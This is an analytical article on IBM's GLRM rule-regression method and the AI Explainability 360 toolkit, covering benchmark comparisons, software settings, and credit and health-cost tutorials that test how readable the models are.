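In classification, GLRM and RuleFit differ by at most 0.004, and each does better on three datasets. EBM does slightly better than GLRM on eight of the nine datasets, even though GLRM could use rules with up to three conditions. Interactions therefore seem to add little on these data, or other losses offset what GLRM gains from them. These tables don't include model size, so they don't show whether GLRM needed fewer rules.

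XGBoost beats GLRM on every dataset in the new test, which supports the suspicion that the 2019 comparison put trees at a disadvantage. On the California housing data, LRRN and boosted trees both had an R² of 75.6% in 2019. In the new test, GLRM again reaches 75.6%, but XGBoost reaches 83.8%. The thresholds may not account for the whole difference, because the software and data splits also changed.

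Tuning probably failed for Wei and colleagues' LR1 model on the bank marketing dataset (bank-mkt), where it ended up with no rules and did no better than the base rate. Zhao and Welsch get an AUROC of 0.784 on such data from plain logistic regression, so single features clearly carry information. LRR's large lead over LR1 on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that longer rules help.

Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) ran the other direct test in *TT-Sparse*, comparing GLRM, RuleFit and other methods with a neural network that they convert into exact logical rules. They report that their network predicts better than existing methods, at lower complexity, across 28 datasets. All three are affiliated with a company that sells applications of their method, so an independent test would be useful.

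Other work has improved on RuleFit or on rule boosting without testing GLRM. Yang and colleagues class GLRM among "expensive full-fledged discrete optimization methods", which fits its exact search but not its greedy heuristic. Their method accounts for the way existing rules' weights shift when a new rule is added, because this shift can make a rule that overlaps with earlier ones more useful than it looks. They score each rule by dividing the absolute value of the sum of the residuals it covers by the size of the part of its output that reweighting the existing rules cannot reproduce.

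They found that refitting all weights alone improved only 57.7% of the ensembles compared with standard boosting. Adding the new score improved 78.9% of the refitted ensembles. The full method had the lowest test error on 23 of 34 datasets when compared with three older boosting methods and SIRUS, which selects rules from a random forest. GLRM's score for a rule also doesn't account for how the weights will change once the rule is added. This matters less if column generation runs until no rule can improve the model, because the optimum then doesn't depend on the order in which rules enter. It could matter more when the search is greedy or stops early.

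Behzadimanesh and colleagues allow conditions on weighted sums of features, such as "0.86 × petal length − sepal width ≥ −0.5". One of their baselines resembles GLRM's heuristic in that it builds ordinary rules greedily from the sum of residuals and refits all weights, though without an L1 penalty. To cut the error by a quarter on the Adult income data, that baseline needed a complexity of 28, while their method needed only 7. But their complexity measure treats a weighted sum much like a simple threshold, and they acknowledge that a weighted sum is considerably harder to work through.

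## What did AI Explainability 360 include, and can people read the models?

IBM released AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), an open-source Python toolkit, in August 2019, two months after Wei and his co-authors presented their paper. GLRM was one of its eight original methods. In 2020, LF AI, the Linux Foundation's branch for AI projects, took over as the toolkit's host and gave it "incubation" status, the first step for new projects.

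*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) introduces the toolkit and sorts explanation methods with a short decision tree. Users choose whether to explain data or a model, and whether to explain one prediction ("local") or the whole model ("global"). They also choose between a model people can read directly ("directly interpretable") and a separate explanation of a finished model ("post hoc"). GLRM and BRCG (the method for short unweighted rule sets) are both global and directly interpretable. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2020) lists LIME as one of two later additions. LIME, by contrast, explains a single prediction of any model by fitting a simple linear model around it.

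A post hoc explanation is often only an approximation of the model, so it can misrepresent it. A printed GLRM is the model itself, and anyone can recompute its predictions by hand, but that alone does not make it easy to understand. In the 2019 toolkit paper, a directly interpretable model is one "understandable by most consumers", where consumers include regulators and loan applicants. According to a footnote, the term as used in the code means only that there is no surrogate model or method, so every GLRM qualifies, however long it is.

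### The software

The toolkit has one class for numerical outcomes, LinearRuleRegression, and one for yes/no outcomes, LogisticRuleRegression. Another class, FeatureBinarizer, handles binarization, by default with nine thresholds per numerical feature. These are the main settings in AIX360's *Directly Interpretable Supervised Explainers*, the reference page for both regression classes:

| Setting | Default | What it controls |
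|---|---|---|
| lambda0, lambda1 | 0.05, 0.01 | Penalty for each rule and for each condition |
| useOrd | Off | Adds the original numerical features |
| debias | On | Refits the final model without the penalty |
| iterMax | 200 | Maximum number of column generation rounds |
| K | 1 | Maximum number of rules added per round |
| B | 1 | Number of partial rules that the search follows at once |
| wLB | 0.5 | Weight of the optimistic bound in choosing the next condition |
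| stopEarly | Off | Ends a search at the first rule length that gives an improvement |

The toolkit's default search settings match the heuristic in the 2019 paper, and no documented setting turns on the exact search. For BRCG, Arya and colleagues replaced integer programming with a heuristic because solvers such as CPLEX are often too expensive. The GLRM classes use the same heuristic module, so users probably cannot get a proof that their model is optimal.

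The function explain() lists the rules and numerical features with their coefficients, largest first, and can limit the list to longer rules. The function visualize() plots the GAM part of the model (the curves for single features) and leaves out rules with more than one condition. It orders the plots by how much each curve varies across the data, so a curve with a large jump that affects almost nobody ranks low.

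Users have also extended the toolkit. In *AI Explainability 360*, a review of the toolkit's first two years, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022) credit Floid Gilbert with a version of FeatureBinarizer that uses decision trees to choose the thresholds. This could help where fixed deciles are too coarse.

Development has since slowed. Safety CLI, a software security database, dates the latest release, version 0.3.0, to July 31, 2023. PyPI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0* page still listed it as the current version in May 2026. According to that page, the GLRM classes require Python 3.10, which is due to lose security support in October 2026. That same May, the *AIX360 by Trusted-AI* page on SourcePulse, a project tracker, showed a code change two months earlier and one pull request in the past 30 days, but rated the project's responsiveness as "inactive". The project has not shut down, but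 new users can expect little support.

### Predicting loan repayment

The AI Explainability 360 credit tutorial uses the FICO data on home equity credit lines. The models predict whether an applicant will go two years without falling 90 days behind on payments. The tutorial gives these results on one test set, with the counts worked out from the printed accuracies:

| Model | Test accuracy | Correct out of 2,468 | Size |
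|---|---|---|---|
| BRCG, heuristic version | 69.7% | 1,719 | 2 rules, 4 conditions |
| Logistic rule regression | 72.6% | 1,792 | 36 terms |
| Neural network | 72.2% | 1,783 | 262 parameters |

The logistic model beats the neural network by nine applicants, which could easily be chance, and beats BRCG by 73. According to the tutorial, the published version of BRCG gets close to 72% with slightly more complex rules, so much of BRCG's gap may come from the toolkit's simpler search.

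The BRCG model is short enough to memorize. It predicts trouble for applicants whose external risk score (higher is better) is 75 or less, or 72 or less if they have more than 17 satisfactory accounts.

The logistic model has 28 rules and eight numerical features, drawn from 14 of the 23 original features. Every rule has a single condition, so the model contains no interactions and 14 plots show all of it. A higher score means a better chance of repayment. Here are the terms for three features:

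| Feature | Terms in the model | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| Months since last credit inquiry | > 0: +0.68; ≤ 0: −0.09 | +0.77 once a month has passed |
| Average age of accounts, in months | ≤ 52: −0.43; ≤ 61: −0.08; ≤ 76: −0.07; ≤ 84: −0.18; slope: +0.15 | +0.77 from the steps between 52 and 84 months, plus the slope |
| Share of installment accounts | ≤ 42%: +0.07; > 42%: −0.17; > 50%: −0.32 | −0.56 from 42% or less to above 50% |

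In a logistic model, adding 0.77 to the score multiplies the odds of repayment by e^0.77, or about 2.2. An applicant whose last inquiry was at least a month ago therefore has more than twice the predicted odds of repayment of an otherwise identical applicant with a more recent inquiry. The two inquiry rules look like exact opposites, but both can be useful if an applicant with no recorded value satisfies neither. Otherwise, one of them would be redundant.

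The effect of account age is spread over five rows of the printed list, between the 7th and the 28th. Someone who read only the top rows would find −0.43 for young accounts and miss almost half of the total. The order of the list can also mislead, because the numerical features are standardized. Their coefficients give the effect of one standard deviation, while a rule's coefficient gives its whole effect. The external risk score is listed below the inquiry rule, but its slope is 0.65, so two applicants four standard deviations apart differ by 2.6 on that term alone.

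The printed model also makes it easy to check for implausible effects. FICO's data dictionary gives the expected direction of risk for most features. Of the 14 features in the model, 11 have a stated direction, and the signs of all their terms agree with it. An opaque model would require separate tests, which might miss exceptions.

### Predicting health costs

The AIX360 health-cost tutorial is a harder test of readability. The data cover 18,350 people in a 2015 US survey, and the task is to predict each person's annual health spending from demographics, income, insurance and self-reported health. Spending is very uneven, with a median of $1,034, a mean of $5,185 and a maximum of $659,952.

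The linear rule model explains 14.4% of the variation in the test data, against 14.1% for boosted trees. The trees overfit badly, explaining 51.5% of the variation in the training data, and the difference on the test data is so small that better tuning might have put them ahead. The rule model's 37 terms are 27 single-condition rules, eight longer rules and two numerical features.

Many of the terms make sense. For example, a stroke diagnosis adds $4,842 to the predicted cost and diabetes adds $3,812. But not smoking adds $1,567. The tutorial gives two possible explanations, which are that non-smokers are older on average (49, against 44 for smokers) and that some people quit because of poor health. The coding may also contribute, because the rule compares non-smokers with everyone else, including people to whom the smoking question did not apply. One of the sample records with that code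 belongs to a two-year-old, so the rule may partly separate adults from children.

The age curve is also odd. Predicted cost falls by $3,938 per standard deviation of age, with upward jumps of $1,848 after 38 and $747 after 54. The model can use only one slope for all ages, so the curve falls again after the late fifties, when costs should rise. Part of the correction comes from a variable about active military service. Its code for people over 59, to whom the question does not apply, adds $1,397. If the standard deviation is about 23 years, as the age deciles suggest, the slope is about −$170 a year and cancels that addition after about eight years. But diagnoses have their own terms, so the curve does not mean that older people cost less overall.

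The model also predicts $891 less for Black people than for white people with the same other characteristics. The tutorial reports this difference without explaining it. Low income also reduces the prediction, and the tutorial's authors suggest that people with low incomes seek less care because they cannot pay. If the race term has a similar cause, using the model to allocate care would perpetuate that disadvantage. An insurer can at least see the term and decide what to do about it.

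Even the tutorial's writers, who note that they are not healthcare experts, found the longer rules difficult. One rule subtracts $2,677 for people outside the Northeast to whom a question about serious difficulty seeing applies. The writers could not interpret it further without knowing when the question does not apply. Another adds $2,211 for people over seven with below-average physical health who were not widowed or separated during the survey round. The condition on health makes sense, but they could not say why the marital conditions raise the cost.

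The tutorial also uses BRCG to identify people with above-average costs. It produces two easily read rules that are correct for 80.9% of people, compared with 83.0% for boosted trees. Only 21.5% of people have above-average costs, so the rules are only slightly more accurate than predicting "no" for everyone, which would be correct about 78.5% of the time.

### How readable are the models?

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their results raise doubts about whether people can read ensembles with hundreds of rules. They suggest choosing a smaller model with a few tens of rules. They also suggest reading the largest coefficients first, plotting the single-feature effects, and ranking and studying the longer rules separately.

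Both tutorial models are of the recommended size, but the advice works much better for the credit model. In the health model, the largest coefficient after the intercept is −$8,058, for a physical health score of −1 or less. A score of −1 seems to be the code for a missing score, and the two-year-old in the sample has it. Anyone with that code also satisfies the rules for scores up to 31.52, 43.05 and 50.22, which together add $8,278, so the net effect of the four rules is $220. A reader who starts with the largest coefficient would begin with a correction for missing data and probably misread it as a huge discount for very sick people.

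The plots can also mislead because they omit the longer rules. For example, if an insured adult was not widowed or separated during the survey round and their physical health score drops from 55 to 50, the plot shows an increase of $298. But two longer rules also start to apply and add another $3,489, so the plot shows less than a tenth of the change. The credit model avoids this problem only because it doesn't have any longer rules.

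Some of the longer rules become clearer when combined. Three of them subtract money from people who are not pregnant and who also lack certain health problems:

- not in poor health AND not pregnant: −$6,614
- no attention-deficit disorder AND not pregnant AND no cognitive limitation AND the question about seeing applies: −$3,975
- not pregnant AND no activity limitation: −$3,779

Pregnancy cancels all three discounts, so it adds $14,367 to the predicted cost of an otherwise healthy adult. For someone who already has poor health and an activity limitation, it adds only $3,975. This interaction is real and useful, but readers can't see it in any single line of the model. The rules would be easier to read in positive form. For example, subtracting $6,614 for people who are neither pregnant nor in poor health is the same as lowering the intercept by $6,614 and adding $6,614 for people who are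 pregnant OR in poor health. The method has no OR, so it has to express such a pattern through negations.

The complexity measure hardly reflects these difficulties. The paper's weighted count is 41.6 for the credit model and 46.6 for the health model, a difference of only 12%. Yet a person can read the credit model from 14 separate plots, while the health model requires plots, eight longer rules and a codebook. A count of rules and conditions is useful for comparing algorithms, but it is only a proxy for how well people understand a model. Arya and colleagues were already more cautious than the GLRM paper in 2019. After building the tutorials, they wrote that interpreting a model with tens of rules may take "a non-trivial investment of effort".

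Wei and colleagues did not test their models on human readers, and there seems to be no published user study of GLRM. The closest evidence concerns BRCG, which IBM researchers entered in FICO's 2018 challenge. According to the 2022 toolkit paper, FICO showed data scientists each entry's explanations without the model's predictions and asked them to work out what the model would predict. Their accuracy made up 70% of an entry's score and their speed 30%. The BRCG entry, which had two rules with three conditions each, came first. This result does not carry over to GLRM, because a reader would have to spend time adding up dozens of weights to answer the same question.

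The same paper mentions GLRM in one practical case. A large financial institution asked IBM to train its data science team, which checks other teams' models. One of the team's four questions was which features matter most to a model in general, and Arya and colleagues list GLRM, BRCG and a third method as ways to answer it. The team tested many of the toolkit's methods successfully, but the paper gives no separate result for GLRM.
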